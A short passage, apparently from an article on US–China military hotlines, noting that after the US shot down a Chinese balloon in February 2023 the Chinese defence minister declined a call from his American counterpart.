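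The hotline also has to work during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.
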